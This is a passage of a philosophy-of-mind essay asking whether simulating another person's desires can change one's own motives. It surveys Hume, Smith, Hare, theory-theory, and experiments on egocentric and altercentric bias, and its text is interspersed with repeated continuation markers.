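Although simulation theorists count Hume as an ancestor, his account of sympathy begins with an inference from effects to causes, which is how theory-theorists think people read minds. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, he writes that people can tell what will move others from what they feel in themselves, which is closer to simulation. But his account of sympathy doesn't need premise 1, because if he is right, someone who works out another person's desire by theory can also end up having it. Modern theory-theorists can reply that the belief that Ann wants tea doesn't turn into thirst by becoming livelier.

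As evidence, Hume points out that cheerful company makes a good-natured man cheerful, and that people of the same nation tend to share a temperament. He thinks sympathy explains this shared temperament better than soil and climate do, since the climate stays the same while a nation's character can change within a century. If he is right, the effects of sympathy can be wide and lasting, as premise 5 requires. But his examples don't rule out other explanations. Hume himself says people also adopt others' opinions because they treat another person's judgment as a kind of evidence, and people of the same nation share laws and schools as well as feelings.

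Hume's theory does predict, more specifically, that people should absorb more from those who are close to them. His example is men from good families who lose their money and move abroad to do manual work among strangers. Their relatives may still despise them, but from far away, and their new neighbors may despise them too, but are not family. Hume thinks this hurts less than the contempt of relatives who live next door. But that would be true even without sympathy if relatives next door had more ways to make someone miserable.

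Twenty years later, Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* came closer to simulation. Smith argues that we can't sense what our brother feels on the rack, so we imagine being in his place and feel something similar but weaker. His examples include a crowd twisting and swaying as it watches a slack-rope performer. Unlike Hume's observer, who starts with a sign of a passion, Smith's mainly imagines the situation that caused it. This explains why an angry stranger tends to turn us against him. We don't know what provoked him, but we can see the people he is threatening, so we share their fear instead of his fury. Perceiving someone's desires therefore doesn't always lead us to share them, and sometimes it gives us an opposing motive.

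Smith is less consistent about whose values the observer uses. When he describes our pity for a man who has lost his reason but laughs and sings, or for the dead, who feel nothing, he says that we imagine our own minds in their condition. This is egocentric bias, and we can't have copied the feeling from them because they don't have it. But in a later passage, Smith describes condoling with a man whose only son has died. He writes that he doesn't imagine losing a son of his own, because "I change persons and characters" with the father. He concludes that his grief is entirely on the father's account and not at all selfish. This looks more like concern than a copied motive, since Smith doesn't come away wanting a son back. But it doesn't show that changing places makes anyone more helpful, because a person can grieve sincerely for someone else and do nothing to help.

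Gordon (1995), in *Sympathy, simulation, and the impartial spectator*, connected this tradition to modern simulation theory. Nanay, in *Adam Smith's concept of sympathy and its contemporary interpretations*, observes that Gordon and several other writers treat Smith's sympathy as a forerunner of simulation, but proposes a different interpretation. Whichever interpretation is right, the link between sympathy and simulation can mislead. Hume and Smith wanted to explain how people come to share one another's feelings, so premise 4 was part of what they meant by sympathy. Modern simulation theorists want to explain prediction, and can accept everything Smith wrote about changing places without accepting that it moves anyone.

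### Must understanding a preference mean sharing it?

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare went further than Hume or Smith, claiming in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that I cannot fully know what another person wants without acquiring an equally strong preference about what should happen to me if I were in that person's position. Being in that position includes having the person's body, beliefs and desires. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, examines the principle behind this claim, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard named Conditional Reflection. According to this principle, if I fully know what I would prefer in a hypothetical case, I must now have a preference about that case with the same direction and strength. Hare thought the principle follows from the meaning of "I", because to think of someone as "I" is partly to endorse what that person wants.

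Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, explains that the preference Hare describes is an actual desire about a hypothetical situation. If Nora fully represents Omar's craving, she will prefer that she get the chocolate *if she were Omar*. She needn't want any as Nora, or want the real Omar to have it. Her new preference is easy to mistake for a copied motive, but it doesn't match any of the four outcomes, and by itself it gives her no reason to do anything with the bar.

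Hare gets from this preference to action by adding that anyone who makes a moral judgment about a situation must make the same judgment about every exactly similar situation, including those in which people have swapped places. Rabinowicz illustrates how this is supposed to work with a teacher who would like to cycle to the office, where two students are waiting. The teacher's preference for cycling has a strength of 4. The students would rather the teacher drove and arrived sooner, and their preferences have strengths of 3 and 2. After imagining being each student, the teacher has three preferences about cycling: +4 in the actual situation, −3 in the first student's position and −2 in the second's. Hare would have the teacher weigh these like any other conflicting preferences. They add up to −1, so the teacher should drive.

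But the three preferences don't conflict, because they are about three different situations. The teacher isn't really either student, so cycling satisfies the first preference and frustrates neither of the others. Rabinowicz calls this the No-Conflict Problem. With Bertil Strömberg, he had earlier proposed that the teacher look for one preference, x, to hold about all three situations, while departing as little as possible from the original three. If distance is measured in the ordinary geometric way, this means choosing x to minimize

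(4 − x)² + (−3 − x)² + (−2 − x)².

The answer is the average, −1/3, so the teacher drives after all. But this result depends on squaring the differences. For preferences of +6, 0 and −3, the squared measure gives +1, while adding up the plain differences gives 0. Rabinowicz admits that he can't explain why the squared measure is the one that agrees with utilitarianism.

However this dispute ends, the teacher drives because morality demands a single answer for every position, not because simulating the students gave the teacher their wishes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare accepted that anyone can escape the constraints of morality by declining to make moral judgments.

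A torturer seems to be a counterexample to Hare's principle. Torturers may understand very well how badly their victims want the pain to stop, and use this knowledge to get what they want. Similarly, an art dealer can know exactly how much a rival longs for a painting and enjoy outbidding him. Rabinowicz raises the related objection that I can know I would want to cause pain if I were a sadist, without now wanting myself to cause pain in that hypothetical case. He suggests that the principle needs qualification, and that it may be better understood as a requirement of rationality, which real people could fail to meet, than as a truth about concepts.

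Hare could reply that the torturer does acquire an equal aversion, but only to being tortured in the victim's place. A torturer who declines to make moral judgments can have this aversion and carry on torturing. This reply preserves the principle but makes it irrelevant to spillover, since the torturer's behavior doesn't have to change. Alternatively, Hare could deny that the torturer fully knows what the victim's suffering is like. But if nobody counts as fully knowing until they have the matching preference, the claim becomes true by definition. People also don't need such complete knowledge to predict one another, and the torturer only has to know what the victim will confess to make the pain stop, so the claim would tell us little about everyday mindreading.

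The argument from simulation requires only that modeling another person's desire sometimes shifts one's own, which is a weaker claim than Hare's principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, for example, that imagining what it was like to be Napoleon may be enough to leave a person ambivalent about the outcome of Waterloo. Torturers and rivals don't rule out an effect of this size. They have strong reasons to act against the people they understand, and a torturer who continues may feel no aversion or may feel some and override it.

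## Theory-theory: its case against simulation and its prediction about motives

If theory-theorists are right, Maya could predict Tom's dinner every week for thirty years without ever running his tastes through her own decision-making. The first premise of the argument from simulation to changed motives would then be false. Theory-theorists have to explain what knowledge about minds would let people make such predictions, and some have also looked for experimental evidence that people don't simulate.

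### What people might know about minds

In *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1995) define theory-theory broadly. They compare people's knowledge of minds to the "folk physics" people use to predict how ordinary objects will move. Knowledge of minds doesn't have to consist of laws, though. It might be more like what people know about cooking or good manners, and some of it might be wrong. Showing that people know no laws of psychology therefore wouldn't refute theory-theory or do much to support simulation.

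Theory-theorists disagree about where this knowledge comes from. Gopnik and Wellman think children build it by testing and revising hypotheses. The classic evidence comes from a story acted out with dolls. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and Sally comes back. Four-year-olds can say Sally will look in the basket, but three-year-olds typically get this wrong. Gopnik and Wellman think the younger children have a theory of mind that does not yet include false beliefs.

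Alan Leslie and Peter Carruthers hold instead that the core of the theory is innate and matures in a *module*, a system dedicated to representing mental states. They can cite a 2005 experiment by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon, in which 15-month-old infants watched an actor who had not seen a toy move from one box to another. The infants looked longer, a sign of surprise, when the actor reached for the box that now held the toy. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman and Lucy Jordan think that infants may only imagine the world as the actor sees it, without forming a belief about her belief. If so, children simulate before they can form the metarepresentations that theory-theorists use to explain how people keep others' mental states separate from their own.

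According to Saxe, two-year-olds can reason about desires that differ from their own, but they need at least another year to do the same with beliefs. They have had both beliefs and desires all along, so she concludes that the delay must reflect how well they understand the two concepts. The delay is therefore hard to explain under versions of simulation theory in which people can predict others without these concepts.

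### Working backward from an action to a desire

In 2009, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum gave theory-theory a mathematical form called *inverse planning*. It works backward from a person's action to the desires that would best explain it, assuming that people plan more or less rationally from what they want and believe. In their experiments, people watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged where the figures were trying to go. These judgments came close to the model's.

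In a simple case, Ann wants either coffee or tea. When she leaves her office one morning, there is a coffee stand by the door and a tea shop around the corner. An observer who knows her habits starts out 70 percent confident that she wants coffee and 30 percent that she wants tea. Ann then walks past the coffee stand.

The observer now needs to know how likely this would be under each desire. People don't always choose the best plan, so the model makes an action more probable the better it serves the desire in question:

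P(action | desire) ∝ e^(value of the action, given the desire)

If walking past is worth 2.2 points more than stopping to someone who wants tea, the odds that they will walk past are e^2.2, or about nine to one. If stopping is worth 2.2 points more to someone who wants coffee, the odds are reversed. The probability of walking past is therefore about 0.9 for a tea drinker and 0.1 for a coffee drinker. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives

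P(tea | walks past) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

If Ann then turns the corner, and the observer thinks this is four times as likely for someone who wants tea, the probability rises to about 0.94.

This calculation does not use the observer's own feelings about tea. They could affect the starting probabilities if she assumes that other people like what she likes, but that would be egocentric bias, and it would not make her want tea.

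A simulation theorist could accept all of this and ask where the 0.9 comes from. The observer might get it from general knowledge about people, or she might run her own planning on each possible desire and see what she would do. Gordon's single planning system, which works in reverse to interpret other people, would use the second method. The match between the model and people's judgments doesn't show which method they use.

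Even an observer who uses her own planning might not need a pretend desire. Goldman once argued that people must be able to run their decision-making offline anyway, because a driver can plan the best route to a restaurant before the group has chosen where to eat. Stich and Nichols reply that the driver may just be solving a problem, like an engineer working out how to build a bridge at a given site. Ann's observer could work out how to get tea in the same way, and Maya could do so with Tom's dinner.

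### Why knowing a desire need not pass it on

Theory-theory predicts that modeling another person's values does not, by default, change one's own motives, because the mind stores what it learns about those values as beliefs. In Stich and Nichols's account, beliefs and desires are stored separately, and Maya's belief that Tom wants the gnocchi is stored with her other beliefs. It can affect what she orders for him, or whether she chooses a restaurant that serves gnocchi, but only if she already has a desire that makes it relevant, such as wanting to please him.

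Stich and Nichols also describe how a simulator could end up with the same kind of belief. Someone who wants to follow a recipe and learns that it calls for cloves will usually come to want cloves. A predictor could run this process offline to simulate another person and arrive at a pretend desire for cloves. The predictor's mind would then label the desire as the other person's and store it as a belief about them, so it would never join the predictor's own desires. Stich and Nichols doubt that people do this. If people do, the pretend desire could leak into the predictor's own motives only while it is active, before it becomes a belief.

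If Maya later forgets whose desire it was, she would be left believing that somebody wants the gnocchi, or perhaps that it is worth wanting. Either belief might lead her to try it, but neither is an appetite for it.

Theory-theory can also allow for concern for others. Goldman suggested that autistic people's apparent indifference to others' distress might come from difficulty with simulation. Stich and Nichols answer that the destruction of the rain forest distresses them deeply, though they would hardly know what simulating it meant. Caring about something evidently doesn't require simulating it, so Maya could want Tom to enjoy his dinner without imagining his enjoyment.

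Theory-theorists can still accept that people's tastes influence one another. Tom's could influence Maya's through *priming*, in which thinking about something makes related ideas come to mind more easily. Predicting his order makes her think of Gorgonzola, so she may notice it when she reads the menu for herself. Reading a recipe could have the same effect, even if nobody wanted the dish. Predicting the order of someone who finds blue cheese disgusting could also prime it and so draw Maya's attention to the gnocchi, whereas leaked disgust should put her off.

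Tom's choices are also evidence about the food. If he orders the gnocchi every week, it is probably good. This should influence Maya most when she has never tried the dish and trusts his judgment, and not at all if she learns that he chose by tossing a coin. The influence should also fade, because by the hundredth dinner she learns almost nothing new about gnocchi from his order. But if she predicts his order by simulation, each prediction would still be another opportunity for his preference to leak into her motives.

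Or Maya may want to fit in. Seon and Chung (2025), in *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others*, studied people who made risky choices while another player observed them. They took more risk in front of a risk-taker and less in front of a cautious player. If people do this to win approval, the shift should shrink when nobody will find out what they chose.

An experiment could separate these influences from leakage by giving two groups the same information about Tom and having them predict his orders equally often. One group would imagine being him, and the other would apply a rule, such as "he orders whatever has the most cheese". Everyone would then choose in private among dishes they already knew well. If only the first group's choices moved toward Tom's, neither evidence nor a wish to fit in could easily explain it. Priming might, because people who imagine being Tom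 probably picture the cheese more vividly. The experiment would therefore need a third group to imagine the food without imagining wanting it.

### Lottery tickets and coffee mugs

If people predict others by running their own decision-making, they should reproduce its quirks without having to know about them, but if they use a theory, they should mispredict wherever the theory is mistaken or incomplete. Stich and Nichols call theory-based predictions *cognitively penetrable*, because the predictor's beliefs or ignorance about psychology can affect them.

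Nichols, Stich and their colleagues based their main test on an effect that the psychologist Ellen Langer reported in 1975. Langer sold people lottery tickets and later offered to buy them back. People who had chosen their own ticket asked for significantly more money than people who had been given one. Nichols, Stich and their colleagues reproduced the effect, then showed observers one of two videotapes, identical except that the person on the tape either chose a ticket or was given one. Observers who saw the person choose did not predict a higher price, although they should have if they were running their own decision-making on what they saw.

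Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, add a case in which people mispredicted themselves, so the error can't be explained by a difference between two people's minds. The case involves the endowment effect, people's tendency to put a higher price on an object once they own it. In an experiment by Loewenstein and Adler, students examined a mug with their school's logo, imagined owning it, and predicted the price at which they would give it up. In one group, the average prediction was $3.73, but when the same students then received a mug, they wanted an average of $5.40.

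Making a prediction also had a small effect on a real choice in the mug study. Students who received a mug without first making a prediction wanted $6.46 for it, $1.06 more than those who had made one. Nichols and colleagues think this was probably anchoring, in which a number people have already considered pulls their later estimates toward it. Anyone who measures spillover by asking people for prices will have to rule out anchoring.

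Anton Kuehberger and colleagues raised a more basic objection to the lottery result. They tried to reproduce Langer's effect and couldn't, and argued that it must depend on some unknown combination of factors, so nobody can be sure that observers have what they need to simulate it. Nichols and colleagues replied that the videotape included every factor their critics had suggested, and that people often predict well from subtler cues, as when they judge whether a driver will let them merge. They also argued that it doesn't matter how hard the effect is to reproduce, because their own ticket holders had shown it and their observers had failed to predict it. That is a good answer if the effect is real but fragile, but not if the ticket holders' prices differed only by chance, because then there was no effect for observers to predict.

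A later test favored simulation. Critics of simulation had argued that people fail to predict another quirk, the tendency to prefer the rightmost of several identical products. Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, found that the preference appears in only one spatial arrangement, and that people predict it correctly when they have enough detail to imagine the situation.

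Detail doesn't always help, though. Stich and Nichols cite a 1973 study based on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which many people followed instructions to give a stranger what they thought were powerful electric shocks. Observers in the 1973 study saw an exact reenactment of one participant obeying to the end, and some played the participant's part. The observers still greatly underestimated how many others would obey.

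Heal accepts that people mispredict such cases. She argues that simulation covers only thoughts that follow rationally from one another, which excludes valuing a mug more because one owns it, since owning a mug doesn't make it better. In 1997, Stich and Nichols objected that she stretches "rational" to fit the results. In one study, 96 percent of people said that a traveler who misses a flight by five minutes will be more upset than one who misses it by thirty. They were probably right, but this reaction seems no more rational than growing attached to a lottery ticket.

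Stich and Nichols suggest that Heal drop the appeal to rationality but keep the underlying idea that pretend states have only some of the effects of real ones. Experiments would have to establish which effects they share. With this change, simulation theory can accommodate the mug study's results, because whatever makes people attached to their possessions may not respond to imaginary ones. But if imagining that you own a mug produces so little of an owner's attachment to it, imagining someone else's attachment may not produce much either.

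### Errors that follow a pattern

Saxe makes a related argument from the direction of people's mistakes. If you predicted where an inner tube would land by sending a miniature one down a model slide, your mistakes would scatter around the right answer. But people who mispredict others tend to be wrong in one direction, often the one their beliefs about minds would suggest.

Saxe's best example is an experiment by Ted Ruffman with two dishes of beads, one holding red and green beads and the other only yellow. A child and an adult watched someone move a hidden bead from the first dish into a bag, but only the child knew that it was green. When asked what color the adult thought it was, most four-year-olds said red. If they had simulated the adult's ignorance, they should have said that she didn't know, and if their own knowledge had intruded, they should have said green. Saxe thinks they were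 applying a simple, mistaken rule that people who don't know something get it wrong.

Adults also use faulty rules to predict other people. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and how they thought their spouse would answer. People claimed about as much responsibility for the good events as for the bad, but expected their spouse to claim more of the good and less of the bad. They had just answered the same questions without this bias, so simulating their spouse with their own mind should have led them to a fairer prediction.

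Simulation theorists often blame wrong inputs for wrong predictions. Saxe accepts this explanation when people assume that others share their knowledge, but says that in other cases it still has to explain why the inputs are wrong in just this way. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* offers alternative explanations and argues that simulation can produce systematic errors after all. Saxe suggests that people's beliefs about minds might help set up the simulation. This explains the errors, but gives up the claim that people can simulate others without a theory of mind.

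The argument is strong for cases about what people know, believe or judge, but none of these examples tests how someone like Maya works out what Tom wants.

### Evidence that people do simulate

Stich and Nichols accept that people simulate in at least one way, by putting themselves in the same situation as the other person. If you want to know what a friend will get when she adds 123, 456 and 789, you can do the sum yourself. You could also take a drug to find out how it will affect her. If it makes you want to sleep, the drug rather than the mindreading has changed your motives.

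Simulation on pretend inputs is harder to establish. One approach is to bias people's own decisions and see whether their predictions about others become biased too. In *To simulate or not*, Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth had 172 people make choices for themselves in either a high-risk or a low-risk setting, then predict what two imaginary people, one cautious and one risk-taking, would do in a medium-risk setting. Those used to high risks predicted bolder choices, as they should if they were using their own biased decision-making, but only for the cautious person. Theory-theorists could also explain this result, because a medium risk may look small to anyone who has just faced large ones, whatever method they use to predict others' choices.

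The group published a fuller study in 2026. According to *New publication in iScience* (Turhan, 2026), the study supports the view that people use their own decision-making to predict others, except others with very strong risk preferences. This exception matters for spillover because a copied motive can change Maya only if it differs from what she already wants, and people may stop using their own decision-making when the difference becomes large.

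Brain damage provides another kind of evidence. If people recognize an emotion in someone's face by partly having it, then losing the emotion should make it harder to recognize. Goldman and Chandra Sripada collected cases of such *paired deficits* in 2005. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Huntington's disease, a degenerative brain disorder. People with the disease have difficulty both feeling disgust and recognizing it in faces, even though their perception and their knowledge about disgust remain intact. But they can still recognize disgust from other visual cues. Luca Barlassina concludes that people use simulation to recognize disgust in faces and theory to recognize it from other cues.

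Carruthers argues against Goldman's account, on which people detect a simulated state in themselves before attributing it to someone else. If Goldman were right, damage to the attribution step alone should leave some people able to introspect but unable to read other minds. Carruthers says no such cases exist.

Many mental states also have no facial expression to mirror. Saxe (2009), in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think*, gives the example of a man who stops at the gym one Monday, finds it closed, and remembers that it is a holiday. Anyone can understand that he had forgotten, even though forgetting a holiday doesn't feel like anything.

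Recordings from single neurons come closest to showing what deciding and predicting share. In 2019, Fabian Grabenhorst and colleagues recorded from the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion and reward, while monkeys took turns choosing between objects that earned rewards. Some neurons tracked the value of an object, even when the monkey had learned it by watching its partner. When the monkey chose for itself, other neurons turned these values into a decision. Separate neurons showed the same pattern of activity before the partner's choices. The researchers named these "simulation neurons", and their activity accurately predicted what the partner would choose.

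The monkeys therefore seem to use the same information about value for both decisions but different cells to reach them. This looks more like Heal's imaginary mind, which has a second mechanism for simulated decisions, than like one decision mechanism running offline. If representing a partner's desires can change one's own, it most likely does so through the value neurons. But the same objects were valuable to both monkeys, so neither had to represent a preference it didn't share. There is some evidence of a similar division in humans. *Neural dynamics of predicting others' decisions* (Stuchlý and Gluth, 2025) cites earlier findings that people value options in the same way when choosing and when predicting others' choices, while other brain signals distinguish the two.

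The separation looks sharper for beliefs. In 2021, Mohsen Jamali and colleagues recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of patients undergoing brain surgery, who listened to short stories and answered questions about what the characters believed. Some neurons tracked whether another person's belief was true or false, and the recordings distinguished other people's beliefs from the patient's own. Theory-theorists would expect this if the brain stores such beliefs labeled as someone else's. But the result doesn't rule out simulation, because Goldman's simulators also have to mark imagined states as someone else's.

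### How much theory a simulation needs

Dennett objected that simulation is really theorizing, and gave the example of someone pretending to be a bridge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, this person believes that no bridge can hold more than its own weight, so they imagine a two-ton bridge collapsing under a three-ton elephant, regardless of what a real bridge would do. Heal and Goldman both gave the usual reply, that people who predict other people already have a human mind to use as a model.

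The reply works better for mental processes than for values. Maya may weigh appetite against price much as Tom does, but she doesn't love blue cheese, so she has to imagine his desire using what she believes about him. Dennett has a point here. If she thinks Tom likes blue cheese because it is salty, when he actually likes the smell, her pretend desire will be wrong in the same way as the imaginary bridge. If that desire leaked into her own motives, she would start craving salt, because she would have copied her theory of Tom's taste.

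One can also argue, more subtly, that simulation is theory. If Maya's decision-making reliably follows the rule that people do what they think will get them what they want, perhaps she tacitly knows the rule, and so uses a theory whenever she simulates. Whether or not this counts as knowing, Maya would still use the same decision-making process to predict what Tom will do and to choose for herself.

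Accounts that mix simulation and theory differ more in what they imply. By 2003, Nichols and Stich had come to think that people probably use simulation for the predictions they tend to get right, such as what someone will infer from a set of facts, and something else for those they tend to get wrong. Saxe objects that a good theory also gives the right answer most of the time. In 1997, Stich and Nichols had described a more specific possibility, in which people simulate how another person's beliefs will change but use a theory to work out what that person will decide. Such people could confuse someone else's beliefs with their own. But they would never run a pretend desire through their own decision-making, so it could not affect their motives by that route.

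Goldman gives simulation a larger role and uses theory mainly to choose the inputs and correct the results. On his account, pretend desires enter the predictor's decision-making and might affect the predictor's own motives, while Heal's account leaves open whether this happens. If people simulate only beliefs, another person's beliefs could still intrude on their own, but copied motives would be much harder to explain than if Goldman is right.

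## When another person's belief intrudes on one's own

Psychologists have studied failures of quarantine mostly with beliefs, partly because mistaken beliefs are easier to measure than borrowed desires. If someone looks for a ball in the wrong place, an experimenter can measure how far off they are, but there is no correct amount to like blue cheese. Spillover would require quarantine to fail in the altercentric direction, from the other person to oneself, whereas simulation theorists have drawn support mainly from the opposite failure, egocentric bias.

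### Knowing too much to predict someone else

De Vignemont and Mercier describe an experiment in which adults hid an object in a bag and then moved other objects around a grid, following instructions from someone who didn't know what was in the bag. Sometimes an instruction fit the hidden object better than anything on the grid. The speaker could not have meant the hidden object, but the adults often reached for the bag anyway.

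Goldman thinks such errors support simulation theory, because a simulator can easily forget to set aside what she knows. He says the same of the "curse of knowledge", the similar errors that experts make about people who know less. A theory-theorist could say that people follow a rule that others are like themselves, but Goldman finds this hard to believe of adults, who make such errors even in simple situations.

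De Vignemont and Mercier are less sure that the errors support either side. The people who reached for the bag may have just matched a description to the object that fitted it best, without modeling the speaker at all. Assuming that others share one's beliefs may also be a sensible shortcut, since they usually do.

The bias is also less reliable than it once seemed. Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff (2013) tested it with an object that moved within a continuous space while a character wasn't looking. Three-year-olds, five-year-olds and adults all predicted that the character would search too close to the object's real location. But when Samuel and colleagues asked adults where a real person standing nearby thought a buried ball was, they answered accurately and showed no significant egocentric bias.

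### Counting dots next to an avatar

The best-known evidence for altercentric bias comes from *Seeing it their way* (Samson, Apperly and colleagues, 2010). Participants saw a picture of a room with up to three red discs on the walls and a human avatar in the middle, facing one of the side walls. Before each picture, they read a word indicating whether to take their own view or the avatar's, and then saw a digit. They had to judge as fast as possible whether the digit matched the number of discs visible from that view. In half of the trials the avatar faced all the discs, and in the other half at least one was behind it.

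The 16 students in the first experiment took 48 milliseconds longer to confirm what they themselves saw when the avatar saw fewer discs, even though the avatar was irrelevant to that judgment. Their own view slowed their judgments of what the avatar saw by 107 milliseconds, about twice as much.

Participants might have kept track of the avatar only because they could need its view on the next trial, so the researchers put the two kinds of judgment in separate blocks. Sixteen new participants showed nearly the same pattern, with delays of 37 and 97 milliseconds. In a final experiment, another 16 people judged only their own view throughout and were told to ignore whatever was in the middle of the room. The avatar still slowed them by 21 milliseconds, while a rectangle in its place had no such effect. Samson and colleagues concluded that people quickly work out what others can see and can't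 easily stop themselves from doing so.

De Vignemont and Mercier accept the finding but regret how weak it is. In the first two experiments, participants were slower and made more errors when the avatar saw fewer discs. When they never had to take the avatar's view, the extra errors disappeared and only a delay of about a fiftieth of a second remained.

### Arrows and goggles

Santiesteban, Catmur and colleagues (2014), in *Avatars and Arrows*, proposed that the avatar's face and body simply point to one wall and draw attention there. This helps when all the discs are on that wall, but when some are on the other wall, the number in front of the avatar conflicts with the total, and people need time to sort this out. The rectangle had a different color on each side but didn't point anywhere, which would explain why it caused no delay.

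To test this, they replaced the avatar with an arrow of the same height and similar colors. Among 28 adults, the avatar slowed people's judgments of their own view by 62 milliseconds and the arrow by 58. In a close replication of Samson and colleagues' last experiment, with 18 adults, the delays were 35 and 33 milliseconds. Since an arrow sees nothing, shifts of attention seem enough to produce the effect.

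In *Altercentric interference in level 1 visual perspective taking*, Furlanetto, Becchio and colleagues (2016) replied that people use arrows to express intentions, so they might treat an arrow almost as if it could see. Their experiment kept the picture the same and changed what participants believed about it. Participants first tried on two pairs of goggles with mirrored lenses, one red and one orange, and could see through one pair but not the other. They then did the dot task with an avatar who wore one pair or the other. The avatar slowed the 17 people analyzed by 46 milliseconds when they believed it could see, but didn't reliably slow them when they believed it couldn't. This is hard to explain by attention alone, because the avatar faced the same way in both cases.

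The result has not held up consistently. Gardner and Thorn (2024) report in *Submentalizing* that another team using goggles found interference whether or not the avatar could see, and that experiments with barriers between the avatar and the dots have also produced conflicting results.

Gardner and Thorn showed the picture first and the digit afterward, so that participants responded to a number in the middle of the screen, with nothing beside it to draw their attention to one side. The avatar slowed people's judgments of their own view by 83 milliseconds in the original order but did not slow them in the new one. In both orders, people made about four or five percentage points more errors when the avatar saw fewer dots. But arrows also increased errors, and in a further experiment the extra errors disappeared among people who judged only their own view. Gardner and Thorn think that people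 who switch between two tasks sometimes lose track and answer the wrong question.

Some findings still suggest that it matters who the avatar is. *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* cites a study in which White participants spontaneously took a White avatar's perspective more often than a Black avatar's. This fits Hume's view that people absorb more from those who resemble them. But people might also follow the gaze of faces that resemble their own more readily, so attention could explain the result.

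Attention and task-switching now seem to explain most of the interference in the dot task better. Even if they didn't, we would learn little about beliefs from the task, because an avatar that faces two of three discs isn't wrong about anything, and participants don't have to reject its view to hold their own. A stricter test would need to include someone who holds a false belief.

### A mistaken smurf and a buried ball

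In a 2010 study by Ágnes Kovács and colleagues, which De Vignemont and Mercier discuss at length, people watched short films of a smurf, a ball and a screen. In the crucial films, the smurf left believing that the ball was behind the screen, while the viewer knew that it wasn't. When the screen came down, there was a ball behind it after all. Viewers pressed a button as soon as they saw the ball, and they were as quick as when they had expected it themselves. The smurf's false belief seemed to have prepared them for a ball they had no reason to expect.

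Samuel and colleagues looked for a similar effect in where people search. Two volunteers, a participant and an agent, stood side by side at a meter-long trough of damp sand. An experimenter buried a ping-pong ball while both watched, then dug it up and buried it again half a meter away. In some trials the agent left the room before the move and came back with a false belief. In others the agent left after seeing the move. The participant then marked where they themselves thought the ball was. If they had simulated the agent's belief and quarantine had failed, their mark should have been closer to the old location when the agent was mistaken.

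In the false-belief trials of Study 1, each of the 34 participants answered a question about the agent just before searching. The question was about either the color of the agent's glove or which hand it was on. The researchers expected a stronger pull after the hand question, because participants had to imagine facing the same way as the agent to answer it. They instead found a pull of about 1.1 centimeters after the color question (d = 0.445, where 0.5 conventionally counts as medium) and none after the hand question. When they combined the two kinds of trial, the effect was no longer significant.

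Study 2 tested 34 new people without the questions. Their marks were again closer to the old location when the agent was mistaken, by about a centimeter (d = 0.423), and 24 of the 34 showed this pattern. On average, participants in both studies marked a spot slightly beyond the ball, on the side away from its old location, rather than between the two locations. The agent's false belief reduced this overshoot, so the average mark was nearer to the ball when the agent was wrong.

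The statistical support was weak too. A Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. The factors in favor of a pull were about 1.3 in Study 1 and 2.5 in Study 2, both below the value of 3 that the researchers considered convincing.

Samuel and colleagues thought that participants' knowledge of where the ball was might be hiding a larger effect, so in Study 3 they took that knowledge away and nearly doubled the sample to 64. The experimenter drew a curtain across the sandbox and told participants that the ball had moved, but not where. In some trials the agent heard this too. In others the agent had heard that the ball had not moved, and so wrongly believed it was still in the old location. Without knowing where the ball was, participants should have been more easily influenced by the agent's belief. But their guesses were on average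 31.4 centimeters from the old location when the agent believed the ball was there, and 28.3 when the agent had no such belief. This small difference was in the wrong direction and could easily be due to chance. The data were about three and a half times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one, which fell short of the researchers' threshold of six.

The researchers conclude that the three studies together fit simulation less well than metarepresentation, which theory-theorists think keeps other people's beliefs separate from one's own. This is reasonable, but Study 3 differed from Study 2 in more than size. As the researchers point out, a pretend belief might influence a search by replacing the real belief that normally guides it, and participants who were only guessing had no such belief to replace. Those participants may also have doubted the experimenter's word that the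 ball had moved. Repeating Study 2 with several hundred people would have tested more directly whether the centimeter difference was real.

Even a reliable effect of the agent's belief on participants' reaches would not have shown that people simulate beliefs. A participant might hold only a belief about the agent's belief and infer from it that the agent will reach to the left. That predicted movement could interfere with the participant's own reach while the agent's belief stayed separate from the participant's own beliefs. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish this possibility from simulation.

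### When the bias does appear

Three earlier online experiments with adults had found no reliable altercentric bias in a similar task. Speiger, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025) found one in *Evidence that altercentric biases ... depend on highlighting the agent's belief*, but only under particular conditions. In their videos, an agent such as a squirrel buried a nut, and the wind blew it somewhere else, sometimes while the squirrel was looking away. In one block of trials, participants had to say where the squirrel would search, and in another, where the nut actually was.

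In two studies of 113 and 157 adults, the squirrel's false belief biased people's own searches only if they had predicted the squirrel's searches first and had also started with the trials in which it was mistaken, so the mere presence of someone with a false belief was not enough to bias them.

This restriction doesn't defeat the argument for spillover, which never required simulation to be automatic. Maya predicts Tom's order on purpose and then places her own, which is roughly the sequence that produced the bias. But Samuel and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the bias. Someone who has just spent a block of trials pointing to the nut's old location has practiced pointing there and setting aside what they know. That practice could carry over to the next block without any influence from a simulated belief.

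Chimpanzees may be more susceptible to this intrusion than people. In a 2022 study by Robert Lurz and colleagues, chimpanzees' searches for hidden food shifted toward the place where another agent wrongly believed it to be. In the sandbox studies, Lurz and his collaborators speculate that simulation might be the older ability and the only one chimpanzees have, while humans have come to rely on metarepresentation for beliefs, perhaps with the help of language.

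### Can a theory that starts from the self explain altercentric bias?

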